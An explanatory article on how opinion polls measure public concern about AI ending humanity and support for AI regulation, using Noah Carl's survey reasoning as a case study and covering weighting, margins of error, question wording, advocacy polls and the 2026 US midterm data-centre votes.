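# Noah Carl and public opinion polling on AI risk and AI regulation

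## Noah Carl and how he uses surveys

Noah Carl is a British sociologist and writer who often argues from opinion polls. Since 2023 pollsters have regularly asked people, especially in the United States, whether they worry that artificial intelligence could cause the end of the human race and whether they want governments to slow it down or regulate it. Campaigners cite the answers as a reason for governments to act. The strength of that reason depends on who answered, how the pollster asked the question, and how someone gets from the answer to the conclusion. Carl is useful to study on that last step because he can be unusually open about his reasoning, though the work discussed here is about migration and war rather than AI.

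Carl earned his doctorate in sociology at the University of Oxford, with a thesis on cognitive ability and political beliefs. In 2019 St Edmund's College, Cambridge, dismissed him from a research fellowship over his work on race and intelligence. An investigation had found "poor scholarship" and collaboration with people known to hold extremist views. His defenders said that his critics had not identified specific errors in his papers and that the college had violated his academic freedom.

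He has since written mainly for online outlets, including UnHerd, a British opinion site, and The Daily Sceptic, a blog critical of Covid lockdowns. He has been a director of the company behind the blog since 2021. He also ran a newsletter, and Reletter's directory entry for it, *Noah's Newsletter*, lists 161 issues. In July 2023 he told subscribers that the newsletter would no longer go out regularly and that he would now write for Aporia Magazine, an online magazine that has drawn wide criticism for its articles on race and genetics.

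A search for articles by Carl about polls on AI found none, but it did not cover the archives of Aporia, UnHerd or The Daily Sceptic, so he may well have written some. The titles of his newsletter posts from May to September 2023 concern Ukraine, immigration, gun violence and similar topics, and none mentions AI.

### Two arguments from surveys

On 26 May 2023 Carl published a newsletter post called "Why open borders isn't feasible", about the proposal that people should be free to live and work in whatever country they choose. He starts from a question that the polling company Gallup has asked in most of the world's countries. Gallup currently asks whether, "ideally, if you had the opportunity", you would like to move permanently to another country or would prefer to stay.

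The title of the post gives Carl's conclusion. However he argues for it, getting from that question to that conclusion requires extra premises. The writer first has to convert a percentage into a number of people. One in ten of the world's roughly six billion people aged 15 and over would be 600 million. The writer then has to assume that a large share of them would actually move if the law allowed it, and that the receiving countries could not absorb them or would not tolerate it.

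The middle premise is the weak one. "Ideally" and "if you had the opportunity" encourage people to ignore money, language, work and the relatives they would leave behind, so the answers measure what people wish for. Those wishes also change with events. According to Gallup, the share of would-be migrants naming the United States as their destination fell from 24% in 2007–2009 to 15% in 2025. But the argument could hold even if the answers greatly exaggerate how many people would move. If only one in ten of those 600 million people moved, there would still be 60 million migrants. The question could even understate migration in the long run, since people tend to follow relatives and neighbours who have already gone.

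Carl later debated the subject with Bryan Caplan, an economist who argues for open borders. In *The Best Open Borders Conversation*, from his newsletter Bet On It, Caplan recounts that Carl let him go through the case and check at each step whether Carl still agreed. Carl made small concessions but did not change his mind. Caplan nonetheless calls him a careful thinker.

Carl's post of 3 July 2023, *How many people have died in Ukraine?*, is a better example of his method because he sets out every step. He began with a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a Ukrainian research organisation, in which 63% of respondents said that at least one friend or close relative had died in the war. The poll sampled adults in territory that the Ukrainian government controlled on 24 February 2022, the day of the Russian invasion. It excluded refugees and people in Crimea and the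 two Russian-backed breakaway regions in the east.

The 63% figure is the share of people bereaved, which doesn't translate directly into a death toll because the number of people bereaved by each death varies. Carl therefore looked for an event with data on both, and used the Covid pandemic. At the end of January 2021, the pollster YouGov asked people in 16 countries whether a close friend or relative had died of Covid. For 12 of those countries, Carl could also find excess deaths per million people, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. The two figures rose together almost in a straight line, with a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect line.

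He fitted a line to the 12 countries and read off the death rate that corresponds to 63%, which was 6,268 per million. He started with a Ukrainian population of 41 million, subtracted the 6 to 8 million people who had fled and the 3 million in the breakaway regions, and settled on 30 million. Multiplying the two gives 188,000 deaths. In May 2023 US officials had spoken of 42,000 civilians and 20,000 soldiers killed, about a third as many.

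Carl attaches six caveats to the figure of 188,000. The most serious is that many people who died of Covid were very old and may have had few friends left, whereas someone killed in a war probably leaves more people behind. The same 63% would then correspond to fewer deaths, so he calls the figure a likely overestimate. He also admits that 12 countries are not many and that KIIS and YouGov worded their questions slightly differently.

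Two of his other checks are less reassuring than they look. When he fitted the line the other way round, predicting bereavement from deaths and then solving for deaths, he got 203,000. With a correlation of 0.96 the two lines nearly coincide, so the results were bound to be close. When he cut all the Covid death rates by 10%, to allow for ageing populations, he got 169,000. But cutting every death rate by 10% always cuts a linear model's prediction by 10%.

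His list leaves out extrapolation. A rate of 6,268 deaths per million is 0.6% of a population, and none of the 12 countries had lost anything like that share to Covid by January 2021, so Carl is extending his line far beyond the last data point. He does discuss the line's shape, and his reasoning there is sound. As deaths rise, more of them affect people who have already lost somebody, and each bereaved person counts only once toward the 63%. The share of bereaved people should therefore level off, and a curve that levels off would give a higher death toll than the straight line.

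Simple arithmetic shows why Carl needed the Covid comparison. Suppose that everyone has *k* friends and close relatives and that deaths occur at random, at a rate *d*. The share of people who have lost someone is then 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*. For that share to be 63% at Carl's death rate, *k* must be about 158. Hardly anyone has that many. The toll may have been higher, the dead may have had unusually many friends, or respondents may use the word "friend" loosely. The Covid comparison corrects for loose usage if respondents were equally loose in both polls. That is plausible but uncertain, because people in a country at war may be more willing to call a dead acquaintance a friend.

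Carl says his headline figure of 188,000 is in no way definitive, but that the official estimates are hard to reconcile with the KIIS poll. Under his model, the US officials' estimate of 62,000 would be right if the average person killed in the war had about three times as many friends and relatives as the average Covid victim. That ratio is large but not absurd, because the comparison is between young soldiers and very old patients.

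Both posts illustrate a difficulty with polls on AI risk, though neither is evidence of what Carl thinks about AI. The KIIS question was about something that had or had not happened to the respondent, and Carl could calibrate the answers against an event with a known death count. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. No past event can calibrate those answers. They measure how people feel about the danger and cannot be converted into an estimate of how large it is.

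### Online panels, weighting and the margin of error

None of Carl's six caveats concerns sampling error, the chance that a pollster happens to reach an unusual set of people. Yet this is the error pollsters usually publish a figure for, and readers of AI polls often think that figure covers other kinds of error too.

Many of the polls on AI use online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters such as YouGov draw their samples from these pools. Gallup's World Poll, the source of the migration question, mostly uses probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. No one can work out that chance for an online panel, because its members chose whether to join.

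Pollsters correct for part of this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Public First (2023), a British polling company, surveyed 2,052 US adults online about AI and weighted them by age and gender, race, education and state, using a procedure called raking. The pollster first adjusts the weights until each combination of age and gender has its correct share, then does the same for race, education and state in turn. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so the pollster repeats the cycle until all the shares are correct at once.

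The margin of error is the range within which a poll's figure would usually fall if the same poll were repeated with new samples. "Usually" conventionally means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, where the margin is widest, the formula is:

1.96 × √(0.25/*n*)

YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 US adult citizens about AI in March 2025 and published a margin of error of 4 percentage points. The formula for a simple random sample of that size gives about 2.9. A year earlier, YouGov (2024) surveyed 1,073 people and published a margin of 3.9 points, while the formula gives 3.0.

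Weighting is the likely reason for the gap. Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes only 250 under 50, although half the population is under 50. The pollster counts each younger respondent twice and each older one as two-thirds of a person. Half of the weighted result then depends on just 250 people. If those 250 are unrepresentative of people under 50, weighting doubles their effect on the result, and the added precision from having 750 older respondents does not make up for it.

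A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how much precision is lost through weighting. The square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people in a simple random sample that would be equally precise. In the example it is 1,000² divided by about 1,333, or 750, so the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 3.6. The more unequal the weights, the greater the loss. YouGov's published margin of 4 points implies that its 1,132 respondents in March 2025 gave the same precision as a simple random sample of about 600. Weighting is usually still worthwhile, because without it the results would be more precise but would describe a population with too few young people.

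The published margin of error matters most when someone compares figures. In the March 2025 poll, 54% of respondents described themselves as cautious about advances in AI, so repeated polls would usually land between about 50% and 58%. Comparing two polls combines the sampling error of both. An answer near 50% would have to move by about 5.6 points (the square root of 3.9² + 4²) between the March 2024 and March 2025 polls before chance became an unlikely explanation, and headlines about rising or falling fear of AI are often based on smaller changes.

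Margins of error are also wider for subgroups than for the whole sample. YouGov (2024) reported that 46% of adults under 45 said AI was making their life easier, against 18% of those aged 45 and over. If each group made up about half of a sample of a thousand, and weighting widened the margins as much as it did in the polls above, the margin on the difference would be around 8 points, far smaller than the 28-point gap.

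A larger sample shrinks all these margins, but it doesn't reduce errors shared by every sample from the same panel. For the 20,810 people whom YouGov asked about extinction, the simple formula gives a margin of 0.7 points. But if people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, race and education, neither weighting on those traits nor asking another 20,000 panel members would remove the difference. This may not matter much on most subjects, but comfort with technology is quite likely to affect people's answers about AI.

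## Polls on whether AI could end humanity

YouGov polled 20,810 US adults on 3 April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov (2023) asked them "how concerned, if at all" they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were very concerned (19%) or somewhat concerned (27%), while 23% were not very concerned, 17% were not at all concerned and 13% were not sure.

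In the first poll, the question before the one about AI ending humanity quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people. YouGov therefore ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from 7 to 11 April. It began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, and left the question about the pause until afterwards. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten chose that answer, but 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, for a total of 46%, the same as in the first poll.

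The letter's warning probably didn't produce the first result. But the comparison doesn't isolate the warning's effect, because YouGov changed several things at once. Dropping the warning could have lowered concern while a list of catastrophes raised it.

In the second poll, 63% of respondents who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A panel of people comfortable with technology might include too many AI users, which would overstate concern. Weighting by age should remove some of this bias, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

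### The same question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has kept asking the question in nearly the same words.

| Interviews | US sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern had fallen only slightly when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. The figure for late 2024 comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article on a marketing website. A fall from 46% to 36% is too large to put down to chance. The rise from 37% to 43% that YouGov (2025) reported between March and June is less clearly a real change, since it is about the most that chance would usually produce.

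The trend depends on the starting point. There was a 9-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026, but no change from April 2023 to spring 2026, although AI became far more capable in those three years. The share of people who were not sure did grow, from 13% to 18%.

The question also follows a different one in each of YouGov's published questionnaires. In March 2025, it comes after a question about whether respondents know anyone who has lost work to AI. In spring 2026, it comes after one about whether they would trust military leaders or AI systems more with decisions about deadly force. A question about machines killing people could plausibly make respondents more fearful when they answer the next one. But YouGov left dozens of questions out of both documents, so respondents may have answered others in between.

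The overall figure can also stay steady while opinion shifts in only one group, or in opposite directions in different groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from 2026, reports concern among 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives, compared with 42% and 45% in 2023. The rise among liberals is much too large to be sampling error, while concern among conservatives has hardly changed.

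Monmouth University found that 44% of US adults in 2015, and 55% in January 2023, were worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The second poll came before both the open letter and YouGov's first poll, so the worry did not begin with them. The difference between Monmouth's 55% and YouGov's 46% does not show that worry fell in early 2023, because the pollsters asked different questions, and Monmouth's was about a threat that humanity might survive.

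### How the question changes the answer

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, point out that respondents asked how "concerned" they are about extinction might think they are being asked how probable it is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. YouGov's second poll suggests that people can think an outcome is likely without being concerned about it. In that poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. Perhaps some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it. The figures for AI were closer, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 46% concerned.

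Elsey and Moss therefore asked about likelihood and worry separately, and specified a time frame for the danger. They surveyed 2,444 US adults online on 14 April 2023, within days of YouGov's second poll. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. YouGov's question had no time limit, so its 44% could include people thinking of a danger centuries away. Some of the gap may also come from the answer options. Elsey and Moss offered "slightly likely" as a step below "moderately likely", and a person with a vague sense of danger might choose "slightly" in their survey and "somewhat" in YouGov's.

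Later polls on likelihood are just as far apart. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), published by the American online magazine The Argument, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said extinction from AI was likely. In October 2025, YouGov had interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and Android Central reported that most of them expected AI to destroy humanity one day. The share could hardly have fallen that far in eight months, so differences in the questions or the samples must account for much of the gap.

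Android Central also reported that most respondents in the Yahoo poll expected AI to surpass people. The two results together do not show that most respondents foresaw a superior AI turning against its makers, because the two majorities need not contain the same people. If each majority were 53% of the sample, as few as 6% of respondents could belong to both (53 + 53 − 100 = 6).

Someone could also consistently expect AI to destroy humanity without ever becoming more intelligent than people. A government or a terrorist group could use a fairly limited system to make or run a weapon. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of US adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. An answer to YouGov's question doesn't show which of these dangers the respondent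 had in mind, which matters when people cite the polls as evidence that the public fears AI escaping human control.

AI looks much less frightening when pollsters ask people to compare dangers. When Elsey and Moss asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also ranked above AI. This is compatible with the high concern in YouGov's polls, because someone can worry about five dangers but name only one as the most likely.

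In August 2025 YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three causes. Sixteen percent picked AI, fewer than picked nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) or an asteroid (22%). That is about four times the share who saw AI as the main danger in 2023, but the two figures aren't comparable. Respondents in 2025 picked an average of about 2.1 causes, so most causes would have gained even if nobody had changed their mind. AI received about 8% of all the choices, and many of those may have been second or third choices.

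A British series that kept the three-choice format gives better evidence of change. In 2016, only 5% of Britons picked robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number* (2023) reported a sudden rise after ChatGPT arrived and AI researchers issued public warnings.

Merely naming a danger can also raise concern. YouGov's second poll in April 2023 first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any particular cause, and 43% of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons but had not said they were concerned when no cause was named. The same calculation gives a minimum of 3% for AI.

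YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. That may be a little harsh, because the general question came first and some people had probably not thought of nuclear war until the pollster brought it up. They might have changed their answer to the general question if they could. Similarly, a question that names AI can bring up a risk that respondents hadn't considered, and all the questions about concern in the table name AI.

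The largest figure came from a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, which found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov had found 45% concerned in the spring. Quinnipiac's wording is much softer, because "potentially" and "threaten" both allow for a future in which everyone survives.

How the polls handled undecided people also explains some of the gap. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer and 18% chose it, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54% (45 divided by 83) and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to 20. The rest could come from the wording, differences between the samples or a real increase in fear, and two polls are not enough to tell these apart.

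### Whether the answers are real beliefs

All these comparisons assume that respondents had a view to measure. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* doubted this, arguing that polls about an idea people know nothing about will always get answers, but that those answers will be easy to sway and won't affect how anyone votes. Survey researchers have long known of this problem. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Elsey and Moss had the same worry about their own poll and said more work was needed to rule out such "pseudo-opinions".

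Extinction from AI is at least a real topic, and the evidence on how easily people's answers shift is mixed. YouGov got 46% twice in April 2023 despite rearranging the questions around the one on AI. But results differ by 20 points or more when questions have time limits, different answer options or softer verbs. Those gaps don't prove the commenter right, since a person with a settled belief could still give different answers to questions that differ in meaning. Nor would stable totals prove the commenter wrong, because if people answered almost at random, as many might switch from "concerned" to "not concerned" as switched back, and the total would barely move. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question some months apart, which is fairly easy with an online panel.

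Nanji reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction in late 2024, against 36% of the whole sample, and that frequent users were more concerned than non-users in 2023. Self-declared knowledge is a poor measure of real knowledge, and people unfamiliar with AI may be more likely to answer "not sure", which would lower the share who report concern. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only the uninformed are frightened.

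The answers also correlate with each other, which random answers would not. Elsey and Moss found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely were also more inclined to support a pause in AI research. A general dislike of AI could produce this correlation without any specific belief about extinction, but the answers would still reflect an attitude rather than chance.

The commenter's claim that the concern has little effect on people is better supported. When Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72% answered a little or not at all. Their stated views may still be sincere, since many people who live near a fault line believe that a major earthquake is coming but rarely think about it. But "46% are concerned" should not be taken to mean that nearly half the population worries a lot about AI from day to day.

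Elsey and Moss also considered whether people were hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish. They asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, a little above the 9% who had said so themselves. Some people may have been holding back, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were.

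Another commenter on the same post largely accepted the objection but disputed its implications. This commenter replied that most people have no "real belief" about AI and extinction that a better survey could uncover, but that their answers still indicate they would be very concerned if the subject became prominent.

In September, Brumfiel (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. The next day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac's 73% result followed two weeks later. As a rough test, this sequence matches what the second commenter would have predicted, although the soft wording of Quinnipiac's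 question makes the result less impressive. Quinnipiac had also asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers to that question had hardly changed.

The political split is harder for the second commenter to explain. Liberals and conservatives leaned the same way in 2023, with conservatives slightly more concerned if anything. As AI became more prominent, only liberals' views shifted. The warnings may have persuaded them, or they may have come to associate AI with companies and politicians they already disliked. Either way, nobody could have predicted that change from the 2023 answers. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor of The Argument, said of her magazine's poll in June 2026 that public opinion on AI was still forming "in real time".

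## Polls on slowing and regulating AI, and their political weight

Someone can fear AI and still oppose laws to restrain it, so organisations that want such laws also commission polls about policy. These are advocacy polls, meaning that the sponsor campaigns on the issue polled. Two of them produced especially large majorities.

### Two advocacy polls

In 2023, YouGov polled US voters for the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for government action against the dangers of advanced AI. Asked to choose, 72% favoured slowing AI down and 8% favoured speeding it up.

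The non-profit ControlAI wants Britain to pass binding laws on the most powerful AI systems, particularly "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than people. YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. Perrigo (2025) reported in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" AI. ControlAI published the results alongside a statement by 16 British lawmakers calling for such legislation.

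Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, says nobody should pursue superintelligence until people know how to prove it safe. If no developer could supply that proof, the law that 87% supported would keep such systems off the market. Yet at least 27% of respondents backed the law without backing the ban (87 − 60). Some may have distinguished between the law, which covers release, and the ban, which covers development. Others probably took "prove" to mean passing some tests, as a new car does. The 87% figure is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a law that kept a product off the market.

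ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives figures for several other policies, including 71% for licensing and 76% for monitoring large computing clusters, but doesn't quote the questions. Some of its descriptions are ambiguous. The 73% who favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence" may have wanted to stop it or only to slow it down. ControlAI also reports that respondents preferred a "government-supervised framework designed to prevent potential dangers" to the current unregulated approach. If YouGov's question used similar words, it described the framework by its good intentions and the current approach only by its lack of regulation.

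### What other pollsters found

In a February 2026 poll by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute's 72% is 9 points higher. But its poll had nine people who wanted to slow AI down for every one who wanted to speed it up, whereas Pew's had about thirty who thought AI was advancing too quickly for every one who thought it was advancing too slowly. Pew offered "about the right pace" as an answer, which probably drew respondents away from both sides. Opinion may also have changed in the three years between the polls.

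Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported almost the same figure, 64%, from a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Pew and AP-NORC use probability samples, so the majority is not just a product of who joins online panels. But respondents who think AI is moving too fast may not want the government to slow it down. They might fear that China would overtake the United States, or that the government would handle it badly.

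Most Americans also want the government to regulate AI more. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, found that 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% in favour of more regulation and 12% in favour of less. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, so it isn't a disinterested academic pollster, but its figure is within one percentage point of Annenberg's.

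The agreement between left and right extends to Britain. For the British Social Attitudes report *BSA 42*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose any number of eight measures that would make them more comfortable with AI. Seventy-two percent chose laws and regulations that prohibit some uses and guide the rest, up from 62% in 2023. This included 76% of the most left-wing third of respondents and 70% of the most right-wing third. Income and digital skills predicted the answers better than politics did.

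Sippy and colleagues describe this as support for regulation, but feeling comfortable with AI because of a law is different from supporting the law. Someone could find a law reassuring and still think it would cost too much, while someone who wants no AI at all might say that no law would make them comfortable. The distinction between campaigners and neutral researchers is unclear here too, since three of the report's six authors work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that has argued for stronger AI regulation in Britain.

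In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 people, released in June 2026, 79% wanted a right to deal with a human being instead of AI in medical care, 76% wanted it in legal proceedings and 74% in education, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really want more AI regulations*. Only about a third felt negative about AI overall, and the researchers were surprised that daily users wanted regulation too. But "regulation" can cover very different policies. A patient's right to see a human doctor would do nothing to slow the development of more powerful AI, so someone could want that right and still oppose a slowdown.

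### Wording and sponsors

These results depend more on the question asked than on who paid for the poll. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans in a poll by AP-NORC, which does not campaign on AI, wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. That is close to ControlAI's 87%, and both questions proposed goals that few people would oppose, without mentioning any trade-off. ControlAI's own results range from 60% to 87% across questions, even though the sponsor, pollster, sample and dates were the same.

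A sponsor can still influence what the public hears, because it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to promote. ControlAI's poll found that only 9% of Britons trusted technology company bosses to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, in Pew's poll of Americans, 59% distrusted companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. Pew's fieldwork fell within the same period as Annenberg's. If Annenberg's 65% and Pew's 67% both hold for the whole population, at least 32% of Americans think the government has done too little and also don't trust it to do the job (65 + 67 − 100). Navigator found that people would most trust independent experts outside government and the industry.

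*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that poll results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. In one British government survey it cites, 28% of people said AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said the reverse, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal. A campaigner could truthfully say that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, and a technology company could truthfully say that only 28% are pessimists, but both would be leaving out the largest group.

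The middle group is also large in Pew's latest figures. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of US adults were equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The more concerned group had grown from 37% in 2021. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different questions and found more negative than positive views in every one. Wording therefore affects the size of the majority, and sometimes whether there is one, but it has not made positive views more common than negative ones among Americans.

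### How much voters care

ControlAI calls its results a "public mandate", which assumes that people will reward or punish a government over the policies they favour. But people can tell a pollster they favour something without having to act on it, as with Gallup's question about moving abroad. Dreksler and colleagues caution that we can't tell from someone's attitude to AI how likely they are to act on it politically.

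The Argument's poll of June 2026 tested this by also asking voters about their priorities. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, 25% thought so but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves 2% who did both. That is about 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73), so expecting extinction apparently made people hardly more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue.

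The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far. A person can care a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first, think the danger is decades away, or doubt that any politician could prevent it. But the reason may not matter much to a government planning its next budget.

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In September 2026, its *Most Important Problem* table had no separate line for AI. The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1%. Gallup's question is a stricter test than The Argument's because respondents have to think of the problem themselves.

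Low salience makes it easier for governments to ignore a majority. Britain's Labour Party promised new AI rules before the 2024 election, then repeatedly delayed its AI bill while it tried to restart economic growth. ControlAI's poll appeared during that delay. Organised interests also have more influence when few voters will change their vote over an issue, and the AI industry is well organised. The political network Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Its affiliated groups supported candidates from both American parties.

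But low salience also means a government can act with little political risk. If two-thirds of people favour regulation and hardly anyone will vote against a party for introducing it, the main obstacles are lobbying and the government's own view of the drawbacks.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first large test of this argument, although the issue was mostly data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Estimates of the share of voters who were influenced by the issue range from almost none to more than half. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told Mills's magazine, *Newsweek*, at an event after the election that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, cites an NBC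 poll from October in which 3% called AI data centres the most important issue. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

All three can be right. Voters asked for the single most important issue have to weigh data centres against inflation and the president, while voters asked whether data centres were a factor only have to decide whether they mattered, and can say the same about many other issues. The second question also mentions data centres by name, which can itself raise concern.

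Local ballot measures offer firmer evidence, because they record votes instead of recollections. By Mills's count, opponents of development won 40 of the 41 contests related to data centres. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted one more defeat for the opponents than Mills did. Ballot measures also avoid the problem of salience. A voter who ranks data centres tenth among issues can't easily express an opinion on them when choosing a senator, but can when voting on a measure about them.

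It is much less clear whether the issue moved votes between candidates. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. Showing that those records hurt them would require knowing how common such records were among Republicans who kept their seats. On data centres, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on the magazine's five-point scale, where 5 is most favourable, and Democrats averaged 1.97. Any election that went badly for Republicans would therefore have removed many supporters of data centres, whatever voters thought about data centres.

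The other evidence on candidates is mixed. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned for tough treatment of data centres. But Reason reports that Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centres, which left Democrats little to distinguish themselves by. They may also have used those advertisements in races that were harder to win. CBS found that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

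Politicians still seem to have responded. Mills reports that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the country's first state moratorium on AI data centres, according to *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, a Washington Examiner column that favours a national moratorium. An issue can therefore change policy without deciding many votes, if politicians think it might decide them.

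Not all of this counts as pressure to prevent extinction. According to *Reason*, voters' main concern was that data centres would raise electricity prices, and Mills also mentions water use and the environment. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor at the *Newsweek* event, argued that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres. That is plausible, but votes against data centres do not show how much each concern contributed to the opposition.

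### What could make AI a bigger issue

Opinion on data centres changed quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans supported building them and 42% were opposed. By May 2026, seven in ten opposed having one built in their own community, according to a Gallup poll cited by Newsweek. Comparing the two figures overstates the change, because the questions differ and people often object to having something built near them that they would accept elsewhere. But the ballot results leave little doubt that opposition had become strong.

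Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, expects AI more generally to follow this pattern. He compares it to the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the right was unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. The magazine's poll contains a hint of the same effect. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, which the magazine describes as the two most exposed to AI.

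Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want stronger public pressure for AI regulation, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they tried to find out which concerns would move people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

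Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups. Their method measures only relative appeal, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it would persuade to sign a petition. Each theme had three messages, so one poor message can drag down the average, as they acknowledge happened with mental health.

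Participants in their focus groups cared about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children's safety may therefore be a more useful theme for campaigners than jobs, even though it scored lower. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news of suicides linked to chatbots.

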